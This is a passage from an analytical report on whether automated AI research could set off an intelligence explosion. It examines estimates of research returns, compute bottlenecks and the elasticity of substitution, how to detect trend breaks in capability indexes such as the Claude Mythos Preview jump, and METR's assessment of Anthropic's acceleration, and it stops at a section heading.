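Forethought and Chan and colleagues both turned estimates of r into forecasts, but from different starting points. Forethought assumes an initial jump in which 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but experiment compute stays the same, so software progress speeds up by far less. In a survey that Forethought cites, five researchers gave estimates from 2x to 20x for how much such a change would speed up AI progress as a whole. Forethought settled on a range of 2x to 32x for software progress alone, with a median of 8x.

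Forethought estimates a 60% or so chance that, after the jump, the feedback loop would accelerate progress further, at least at first. It also estimates that the explosion would have about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent pace from compute and software together. Forethought attributes half of that pace to software, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software advances at the recent pace.

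These figures assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe, and Forethought says it has little confidence in the exact numbers. The 8x jump also accounts for much of the projected progress. Even if r were exactly 1 and the pace never increased again, one year would bring eight years of software progress, equal to four years of overall progress.

Chan and colleagues assume no jump and start from the present pace, with efficiency doubling about every 4.5 months. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which they averaged from Ho and Whitfill's results, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the previous one. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

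The calculation is correct, but it depends on r staying at 1.4 and on no other bottleneck appearing. At these values all the doublings together take only about 19 months, so the tenfold pace arrives about two months before the equation reaches infinity. The result comes from the part of the curve where the equation is least reliable. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested such equations mostly on growth of a few percent a year.

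The forecast also depends on the gap between λ and β, because r determines only whether progress accelerates, and the gap determines how quickly. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with people duplicating each other's work. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be unchanged, but each doubling would take about 87% as long as the last, and reaching the tenfold pace would take about 32 months instead of 17.

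### The argument that the loop is too weak

The futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam argued in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he thinks the diminishing returns would remain even with full automation. He doesn't expect runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough. His follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), describes the five-to-ten figure as tentative.

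One of his inputs comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If output rises as a power of token use, the exponent is only about 0.1. Using that as λ in the earlier example, with β still at 0.5, would give an r of 0.2, a fifth of the 1 needed for the acceleration to sustain itself.

But tokens are a poor measure of research labour. When they are cheap, people use them on work of little value, including checks and failed attempts, so token use can grow much faster than useful work. The number of experiments also depends on how many chips are available, and it doesn't show whether the experiments became larger or better chosen. People were still directing the work, so the ratio reflects a mixed team in which human attention may have been the scarcest input, and we can't use it to estimate what a second million automated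 researchers would add.

Naam also points out that OpenAI's models reached 80% success without human help only on research tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas the equivalent length on coding benchmarks is hours. This is good evidence against full automation arriving soon, but it provides little evidence about r, which concerns what happens after full automation.

His objection to Chan and colleagues' λ is stronger. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents to a hard problem often produces quickly shrinking gains, and sometimes the gains stop. If each doubling of the workforce adds only a fixed amount to the pace of progress, the loop cannot sustain itself while ideas keep getting harder to find. However, most of this evidence comes from many agents working on one problem, whereas a research programme has many problems to divide among them. Naam notes that output on separate jobs can grow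 almost in proportion to the number of workers. Better software can also make each researcher more capable, which avoids the limits on parallel work.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how far the present loop is from sustaining itself, which provides a check on the size of Naam's gap. They set r at 1 because efficiency and research inputs had each been growing about 3x a year. For the loop to sustain itself, every doubling of efficiency must then double research productivity. The ECI rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so a doubling adds about 4.5 points, and each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate from engineers' reports that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising.

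On these numbers, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, so it is too weak by a factor of 1.7, compared with Naam's five to ten. The result is sensitive to both inputs. If efficiency grows 10x a year while research inputs still grow 3x, the threshold falls to about 7% per point and the loop is already strong enough. If efficiency grows only 2x a year and engineers overstate their gains by a factor of two, the loop is about five times too weak. Naam's range is possible, but in this calculation it requires pessimistic values for both inputs. Research inputs may also now be growing faster than 3x a year, which would lower the estimate of r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

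Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives two other arguments on Naam's side. The first is that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, as the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude. That makes an explosion less likely, but every model in this debate already assumes that ideas get harder to find, and the outcome depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to compensate. The second is Naam's point that AI progress had not yet accelerated, which METR's November report on Anthropic has since weakened.

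### Faster progress from a loop that fades

Progress can speed up a great deal even if r is below 1. Ord also uses the term recursive self-improvement for loops that only multiply the speed of progress, or whose gains soon fade. In the λ = 0.4 case, the pace falls from the first month onwards, but from a high starting point. Suppose that efficiency doubled every 4.5 months before full automation, as Chan and colleagues assume, and that automation initially cut this to one month. Each doubling would then take 7% longer than the last, and the pace would return to its old level after about four years.

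In those four years efficiency would double about 22 times, compared with 11 at the old pace, unless it reached a ceiling first. The 11 extra doublings amount to a factor of about 2,000. Most of the extra progress would come early. Efficiency would double about nine times in the first year, which would have taken more than three years at the old pace. After two years, research would still be going about 1.7 times as fast as before automation.

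## Whether limited compute would hold automated research back

The equation behind these forecasts includes the number of researchers but not the chips they experiment on. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether an idea for a better training method works, so they train a model with it and look at the result. OpenAI's hypothetical 20 million automated researchers would have ideas far faster than its present staff, but they would have to test them on the same chips. If testing limits progress, most of the new workforce would be waiting for chips, and capability would keep rising about as fast as companies add computing power.

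### Substitutes and complements

How much the waiting matters depends on how well thinking can replace testing. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$F(K,L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, F is the research effort they produce together, and γ is the weight on compute. σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour; Kwa varied the same quantity for code and other work. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour can raise research effort only up to a limit set by compute. If it is exactly 1, the function becomes K^γ L^(1−γ), the form of Greenblatt's formula. More labour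 then always helps, but each further gain takes more of it.

Set today's compute, labour and research effort all to 1, give the two inputs equal weight, and let labour grow while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5,

$$F = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2L}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which can never exceed 2. An unlimited supply of researchers would at most double research output. For any σ below 1 the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), so at an elasticity of five-sixths, or about 0.83, the exponent is 5 and output can rise 32-fold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses both cases, along with an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which sceptics of an explosion have applied to AI.

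| Elasticity | 10x labour | 1,000x labour | 1 million x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.7 | 2.4x | 4.5x | 5.0x | 5x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 24x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | 1,000x | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3x | 270x | 250,000x | no limit |

The rows give fairly similar results with ten times the labour but very different results with a million times. This makes the elasticity hard to measure, because the data come from companies whose mix of staff and chips has changed far less than automation would change it.

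The ceiling also depends on the weights given to compute and labor. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute gets the other two-thirds of the weight, the ceiling falls from 2x to 1.5x at an elasticity of 0.5, and from 32x to under 8x at 0.83.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into the standard equation for algorithmic progress and worked out when progress could explode on fixed hardware. If labour and compute are substitutes, the usual condition applies, and r (the return to research) must exceed 1. At an elasticity of exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, so with a weight of a third, r would have to be above 3. When Ho and Whitfill applied this correction to their own estimates of r, all of them fell below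 the threshold.

If the inputs are complements, research effort stops growing once it reaches the ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows whatever the value of r. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research advances. If they did, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

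In practice, companies would keep buying chips. Once labour was abundant, research effort would grow in step with experiment compute, as it does in Whitfill and colleagues' model of time horizons. Automation would speed up progress for a while, then growth would return to a rate set by compute. Forecasters could go back to extrapolating from investment plans, starting from a higher level.

### What four companies' spending shows

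Nobody has run an AI company with a million times the staff and the same chips. Whitfill and Wu looked instead at how companies had responded to changing prices. They collected headcounts, wages, training compute and the rental price of chips for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. A company that wants its research as cheaply as possible will use more of whichever input becomes cheaper, and the size of the shift reveals the elasticity:

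$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If σ is 2 and wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use four times as much compute per employee.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and compute per employee rose by even more. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in their data. On this estimate, labor substitutes strongly for compute, so limited compute would not put a ceiling on automated research.

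They then changed one assumption. Perhaps researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and small ones teach them little. The input that matters is then the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

If an experiment a thousandth the size of the main training run is informative enough, x is 1,000. Training runs have grown so fast that near-frontier experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their budgets to compute, which is consistent with their being unable to do without these experiments. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which rises to 0.42 when the guesswork is included. An elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable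 from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same observations can therefore support either no limit or an absolute one. This contrast survived most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, such as starting in 2020 or using DeepMind alone, but one check weakened it more than they acknowledge. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 and so in the range for complements. The standard error was about 0.1, so the data cannot establish whether the true value is above or below 1. Even at 0.89, the ceiling with equal weights is over 300-fold.

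The data on research compute is the weakest input. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the data, so the second estimate concerns an input that never varies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the results if it were the same factor every year, but both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade.

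The estimates give some reason to prefer the second version. If the first were correct, adding the size of the main training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it enormously. The same thing could happen if both versions were wrong, however. The choice between them depends on whether useful experiments have to grow as the main training runs grow, which spending data cannot show. Chan and colleagues also identify this as the open question and call the evidence mixed.

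Forethought argues that if algorithmic progress strictly required near-frontier experiments, it would already have slowed, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. By current estimates, training compute grows 5x a year and the world's stock of AI computing power about 3.3x, so the number of frontier-sized runs the world could perform falls by about a third each year. Algorithmic progress has shown no matching slowdown. This is good evidence against a strict limit on the field as a whole, but weaker evidence about any one company, because the leading developers have been taking a growing share of the chips and may have maintained their own supply of large experiments.

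### Experiments on the limit itself

By autumn 2026 the estimate had not improved. In September, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, described the 2025 findings as inconclusive and listed no newer ones. Tadepalli, whose model dates from October, acknowledged that limited compute for experiments could hold progress back but left the question to future research.

Ho and Whitfill think we would now learn more from experiments than from further statistical analysis of old data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and counting the innovations each group produces. They would also test how often a method that works in a small training run still works in a large one, and measure under controlled conditions how much progress comes from data. Cost is the obvious difficulty, because checking a method at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which only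 a handful of companies can afford.

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to randomise both labour and experiment compute across teams. They suggest that randomising AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. Their cheapest option is a survey asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would probably not settle much. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, by 40% at 0.83 and by 41% at 1. Managers cannot guess accurately enough to tell an elasticity of 0.5, which limits the gain from extra labour to twofold, from an elasticity of 1, which sets no limit. An experiment with AI labour is more promising because a company could give one team a hundred times as much as another. At that ratio, the three elasticities imply gains of about 2x, 6x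 and 10x, which a reasonably large trial could tell apart. However, the result would apply to AI labour of today's quality, and better researchers may need fewer tests.

### Efficiency gains that come from scale

Compute may limit algorithmic progress in another way, even if testing ideas takes little of it. Some methods reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in larger training runs. For example, a method might cut it by a factor of 10 at one scale and by a factor of 20 when the run is ten times larger. A company that adopted this method and then scaled up tenfold would appear to have doubled its algorithmic efficiency, although its researchers had discovered nothing in between. It would not have seen that doubling if its hardware had stayed fixed.

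*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the most direct evidence that this has happened. Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and his co-authors tried to account for that gain by measuring its parts. They replaced individual components of a small transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7x, but the improvements overlapped, and together they gave only 7.9x. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of ten, so the total gain they could find at small scale was less than a hundredfold.

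They looked for the rest by training models of different sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. This gap widened with scale, but they found no such widening between an early transformer and a modern one.

The other innovation whose value depended on scale was a correction to the balance between model size and training data. Developers had followed a rule that made models too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and the waste grew with the size of the training run. Extrapolating the study's results to the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, which was well below that of the largest models, gives a combined gain of 3,360x from the innovations it covers. The transformer and the corrected balance account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic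 scale.

The figure depends on a long extrapolation. In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that the experiments stopped at around 10^18 calculations, while the conclusions concern runs of around 10^23. The effect of scale could change over that range. The experiments also left out post-training, where much of the progress since 2024 has taken place. Even so, they measured a widening gap between the two designs, which shows that some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs.

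This affects how likely an explosion looks, because r is usually estimated as if all measured efficiency growth came from research. If half of the efficiency growth in language models came from scaling up, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.89 would fall to about 0.95, just too low for progress to accelerate. The true share is unknown. Ho's faster estimate of efficiency growth would roughly double r, so the two corrections could nearly cancel. Ho concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, but still possible.

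### Efficiency gains that come from data

Ho doubts that better algorithms alone can explain the measured rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10x a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient. Their designs are not that different, but the training data changed a great deal, from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models to teach the skills that developers want.

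The choice of training data can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, learned from the outputs of a larger model and kept 97% of its capabilities, with about 3% of the compute used to train the larger one. But the larger model had to be trained first, and the 3% leaves out that compute. Copying from a stronger model helps a company catch up using little compute, but it cannot take the leader past the best model it already has. Savings of this kind therefore overstate how fast the frontier could advance on fixed hardware.

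Data cannot be the whole explanation either, since some studies try to exclude models trained in this way and still find very rapid progress. But data fits the recent past better than scale does. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if new gains appear only in larger training runs.

If data is the main source of progress, the outlook for automated research depends on where the data comes from. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models now attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. AI workers could build millions of such exercises, and AI research suits the method because an agent can make a change and measure the effect.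 Biology is harder because getting an answer may take weeks in a laboratory. An acceleration driven by data could therefore be fast in some subjects and barely visible in others. It would also need compute, since every practice attempt uses chips.

### Ways around the limit

The simplest way around a compute limit is to learn from smaller experiments. The ceiling on research effort rises in proportion to the number of useful experiments, so if automated researchers could get the same information from tests a tenth of the size, a ceiling of 2x would become 20x. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models. But one of the two studies they cite for this is the source of the mistaken rule about model size and data. Its experiments were too small, and developers who followed the rule wasted compute until a later study with larger models corrected it. Small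 experiments are useful, but they can also miss the methods that matter most at scale. Ho says that reasoning training, for example, would probably have looked worthless on a model the size of GPT-2.

Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train a model of given capability with half the compute, and so run twice as many experiments at that level. If the automated workforce also doubles, both inputs to research have doubled, and under the production function research effort doubles whatever the elasticity. The condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1. Forethought thinks this removes the objection's central premise that one input stays fixed.

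A company normally uses better algorithms to train a more capable model with all of its chips, so experiments near the new frontier take as many chips as before. It could instead hold capability constant for a while, steadily reduce the compute its models need, and use the freed compute for research. That would work well for improvements that carry over to larger models and badly for the ones that depend on scale.

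Better judgement about what to test would help too. Able researchers drop weak ideas early, stop failing runs and design experiments that answer several questions at once. In some situations, AI systems already predict more accurately than human experts which ideas will succeed. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right for a company with the same chips, the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7 is too low for AI, because it allows only a fivefold gain from unlimited labour.

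Forethought finds any ceiling below 10x implausible and puts the elasticity most likely between 0.83 and 1. It bases this view mainly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. In this range, limited compute would barely slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop the later ones. The gain from choosing experiments well is also limited. If one experiment in ten now teaches researchers something, choosing perfectly would make research at most ten times as productive, and after that harder ideas would again require more experiments.

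Forecasts of rapid software progress differ less than the arguments about compute do. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year despite limited compute. Ho, who expects compute to be a strong constraint, puts the chance of that much software progress in a year at about 15%.

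## How to tell a real trend break from a jump or a new training method

If automated research sped up AI progress, capability scores would start to rise faster. But scores have risen faster before for other reasons, so a forecaster who sees an apparent speedup has to check whether it is real and then find out what caused it.

### Fitting two lines to the frontier

The usual method is the comparison of two slopes that Anthropic makes with the AECI. If the lines before and after the break have to meet, the equation is

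$$y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\;t-\tau)$$

Here y is the capability score, t is time and τ is the date of the break. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it, so the speed-up is (b + c)/b.

Epoch AI applied this method to the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the models that beat every earlier one, which left 17. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted the two lines for each, and chose 8 April 2024, the date with the smallest errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

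Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more parameters to adjust. Epoch therefore compared them on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, including the break date. Both favoured two lines, by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. When Epoch repeated this on random resamples of the data, two lines scored better about 90% of the time on one criterion and 80% on the other. A break probably happened, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3x to 3.1x, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

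Much of the uncertainty about the speed-up comes from the earlier slope, which could be anywhere from 6 to 11 points a year. Dividing the later slope of 15.5 by those values gives a speed-up of 2.6x or 1.4x. The early scores are imprecise because few benchmarks cover the older models. The interval for the original GPT-4 is 18 points wide, which is more than a year of progress even at the faster rate. An unusually slow baseline also produces a high ratio without any recent change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave this warning with its November estimate for Anthropic, since growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been abnormally low.

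Keeping only record-setting models also throws away most of the data, including any later model that falls back to the old trend line. It misses the best models if companies keep them private. Zvi notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview, but that adding unreleased models turns the jump into a steeper slope and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7x to 1.9x. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. In a later analysis, Epoch drew the frontier in four ways, including one that interpolates between releases to remove this effect, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

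A combined trend can accelerate even when none of its parts does. In Todd's example, OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's about 10x. Their combined revenue grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026, largely because Anthropic made up a growing share of the total. A capability frontier drawn across several companies bends upwards in the same way when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one.

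### The acceleration of 2024

Growth in the time horizon also sped up in 2024. Epoch's two-line method gives a 40% increase in the growth rate, starting in October. The essay *METR Time Horizons* gives a much larger change, from about 3.3x a year to 10x, or a speed-up of about 1.9x on a log scale. That estimate came after METR had added longer tasks to its set and removed flawed ones.

The most likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and other developers soon followed. They trained these models with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Epoch's best estimate of the break date on the ECI is five months before o1-preview, but the method may have put the break too early. It fits two lines that have to meet, so it cannot show a sudden jump. If scores jump in September, the second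 line has to start climbing earlier to reach them.

Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis dropped this restriction. One of its eight candidate curves used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allows a jump as well as a change of slope. To test how well each curve forecast, Epoch AI fitted it to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A flexible curve can match the past closely and still do badly on this test. The separate lines did best on the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On each measure, however, several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so the data cannot distinguish a shift to a faster steady rate from continuing acceleration.

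The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A model taking this test has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, so the result supports the idea that a new training method raised scores mainly where developers applied it. The support is weak because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models and could easily have missed a break.

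The slope nearly doubled without automated research, so a change of that size does not prove that research has been automated. In April 2024 the leading models had time horizons of less than ten minutes, so they could do very little research. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged stayed flat until the end of that year. Larger training runs were not the main cause either. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, describes large gains in 2025 that came mostly without them. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to 25% in less than a year.

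An acceleration from a new method may also fade. Suppose a company spends 100 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold adds only 9% to the total. The next tenfold increase adds 82%, and the one after that multiplies the total by 5.5. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total compute budget. Developers quickly went through the early increases, which add little to the total. In notes to its data, Epoch estimates that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as pre-training for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. A slide xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 three months later implied that the model used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, though Epoch thought the true figure was lower.

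*METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but the ECI showed no slowdown by September 2026. Adding 15.5 points a year to GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 gives about 167 thirteen months later, and GPT-6 Astra was at 166. Reinforcement learning may still have had room to grow, or its gains may have been fading while AI help with research began to make up the difference. Automated research could therefore be contributing even when the trend stays steady, and a steeper trend can have other causes.

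### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's frontier models up to Opus 4.6 had followed a line rising 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. Anthropic calculated the slope ratio with the break at each of its three previous models and got results from 1.86x to 4.3x. Moving the break ten weeks, from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to that of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, raised the estimated speed-up from the lowest of these values to the highest.

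A single jump would produce this pattern. Suppose the old slope b never changed and one model landed J points above the line, T years after the chosen break. A second line drawn from the break up to that model has a slope of b + J/T, so

$$\text{slope ratio} = 1 + \frac{J}{bT}$$

With a one-time jump of J = 5.8 points and a constant underlying rate of b = 13.6 points a year, the slope ratio is 3.6x for a break at Opus 4.6 and 2.2x for a break at Opus 4.5, both close to Anthropic's figures. If later frontier models stayed 5.8 points above the old line, the ratio would fall to about 1.4x one year after the break and keep falling, whereas a real doubling of the slope would keep it at 2x. Anthropic did not know in April which of these would happen.

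Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and conceded that it was the weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old line, within the error bars, which suggests that Anthropic's models in general had not started to improve faster. Anthropic scored the later Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25, which put it at 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. Neither Opus model set a record, so neither entered the slope calculation or changed the ratios.

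Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview came out too close together, though, for Opus 4.7 to show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. A model's score reflects the help that earlier models gave in building it. Anthropic made this point about Mythos Preview, whose own effect on research could appear only in later models.

Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the bend. The people behind the advances Anthropic could identify told interviewers that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support publicly, because it wants to keep the advances secret. It gave outside reviewers more detail. Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, and found that the contributions were smaller than they first seemed. In some cases, the model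 had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. These cases are useful evidence of how well Mythos Preview does research, but they happened after it was built, so they can't explain why it scored so highly.

The size of the jump is a better argument for Anthropic's conclusion. According to Todd, Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate in February that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. Under the formula in Greenblatt's Redwood Research post, doubling research labour makes overall progress about 1.3x as fast. At that rate, getting 5.8 points ahead of the old trend line would take about 16 months, but Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview. Even the 2x estimate is doubtful, because METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, given its small sample, coarse questions and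 framing.

Todd prefers two other explanations: the jump was a fluke or catch-up, or it came from an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. On Epoch's scale, ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points, so the extra 5.8 points would need only about 2.4 times as much compute as the trend implied. The AECI is a different scale, so this estimate is rough, but it shows that the training run need not have been enormous. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also attributes the jump to size and cites Opus 4.7's return to the trend line as support.

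This explanation is compatible with Anthropic's. The human advances may have made such a large model worth training, or they may have helped mainly at that scale, in which case Opus 4.7 would have gained little from them. The Indian Express reported that METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025. A larger run is therefore a poor explanation for the whole period, though it could still explain one jump within it.

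Whether Mythos Preview was a jump depends on which models it is compared with. Todd cites a conversion of Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale that puts it at about 161, roughly on the industry's trend since 2024. He first treated this as a disagreement between two indexes, but a reader pointed out that both graphs use the same scores from Anthropic and the converted one only adds models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's own past trend and about where the industry's trend predicted the leading company would be, which is consistent with Anthropic having been behind and caught up.

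Time-horizon measurements could not settle the question. Todd expected from the AECI score that Mythos Preview would have a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success and six hours at 80%, but METR's longest task took people 30 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that the model completed some tasks of about 16 hours, the length beyond which METR considers its estimates unreliable.

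In spring 2026, the available evidence favored a one-off jump. By November, Anthropic's later models, most of them unreleased, had made a change of slope more likely, so the apparent jump may have been the start of a real trend break.

### Ruling out other causes

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, but the acceleration counts only if its causes "likely relate to the automation of AI R&D". Applying a rule like this requires checking for several other causes first.

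Compute is the easiest explanation to check for anyone who can see a company's records. Faster growth in training compute can explain a modest change in slope but is unlikely to explain a lasting doubling. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, gaining another 15.5 points a year from compute alone would require compute to grow more than 50x a year instead of 5x. But the total can hide a shift between uses, as it did when reinforcement learning grew from a tiny share. Models may also use more compute while answering. Anthropic uses each model's score at its best setting for thinking and effort, so part of a rise could come from newer models being able to think for longer. Comparing models at an equal cost per task would separate this effect from better training.

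A new method should produce a jump or a new slope among the models that use it and leave the others on their old line. Epoch tests for this by fitting separate lines. Comparing progress on tasks that the method doesn't suit also helps, as with WeirdML. But this comparison cannot rule out automated research as the cause, because AI systems doing research would probably also make their fastest progress on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The method's history matters more. If people devised and tested it before AI could help much, as with reasoning models, automation did not cause the break.

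The effect of new data is harder to isolate because developers often change their data and methods together. The cleanest test is to train two small models with the same recipe, one on the old data and one on the new. If the new data explains the gain, the next step is to find out who made the data. Buying a large collection of expert-written problems may be hard to repeat every year, but if the company's AI agents built the problems, part of the gain attributed to data came from research automation.

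Hiring alone is unlikely to double the pace of progress. By Greenblatt's formula, a company would need more than five times the research labour, and payroll records would show such a sudden increase. But recruiting a strong team or reassigning many researchers to work on coding agents could produce a smaller change of slope, such as a 20% or 30% improvement on coding benchmarks, without any AI help.

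Finally, scores can rise because developers train models on the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks. Anthropic was most uncertain about its choice of benchmarks for the Mythos Preview result, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. When it removed whole families of benchmarks, the slope ratio stayed fairly stable, but the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and methods. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size. Anthropic also refitted the index for each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to test whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears, before harder benchmarks exist to place it properly.

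The best check is a set of tests that outsiders write after training has finished and that include work with no simple right answer. If scores rise as fast on these tests as on the familiar benchmarks, training for the test probably doesn't explain the rise. If they rise more slowly, the acceleration may still be real in programming and mathematics. That would matter a great deal for AI research, which is largely programming, but it wouldn't justify assuming the same pace in biology or law.

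## Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025

METR was able to make many of these checks inside Anthropic in the late summer and autumn of 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that its use of AI in research was probably the main reason.

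METR had reason to expect a smaller number, because research gets harder as it advances and much of a company's progress depends on growing compute. METR therefore thought a clear acceleration of the whole company would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. According to Zvi, the team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration.

### What METR could see

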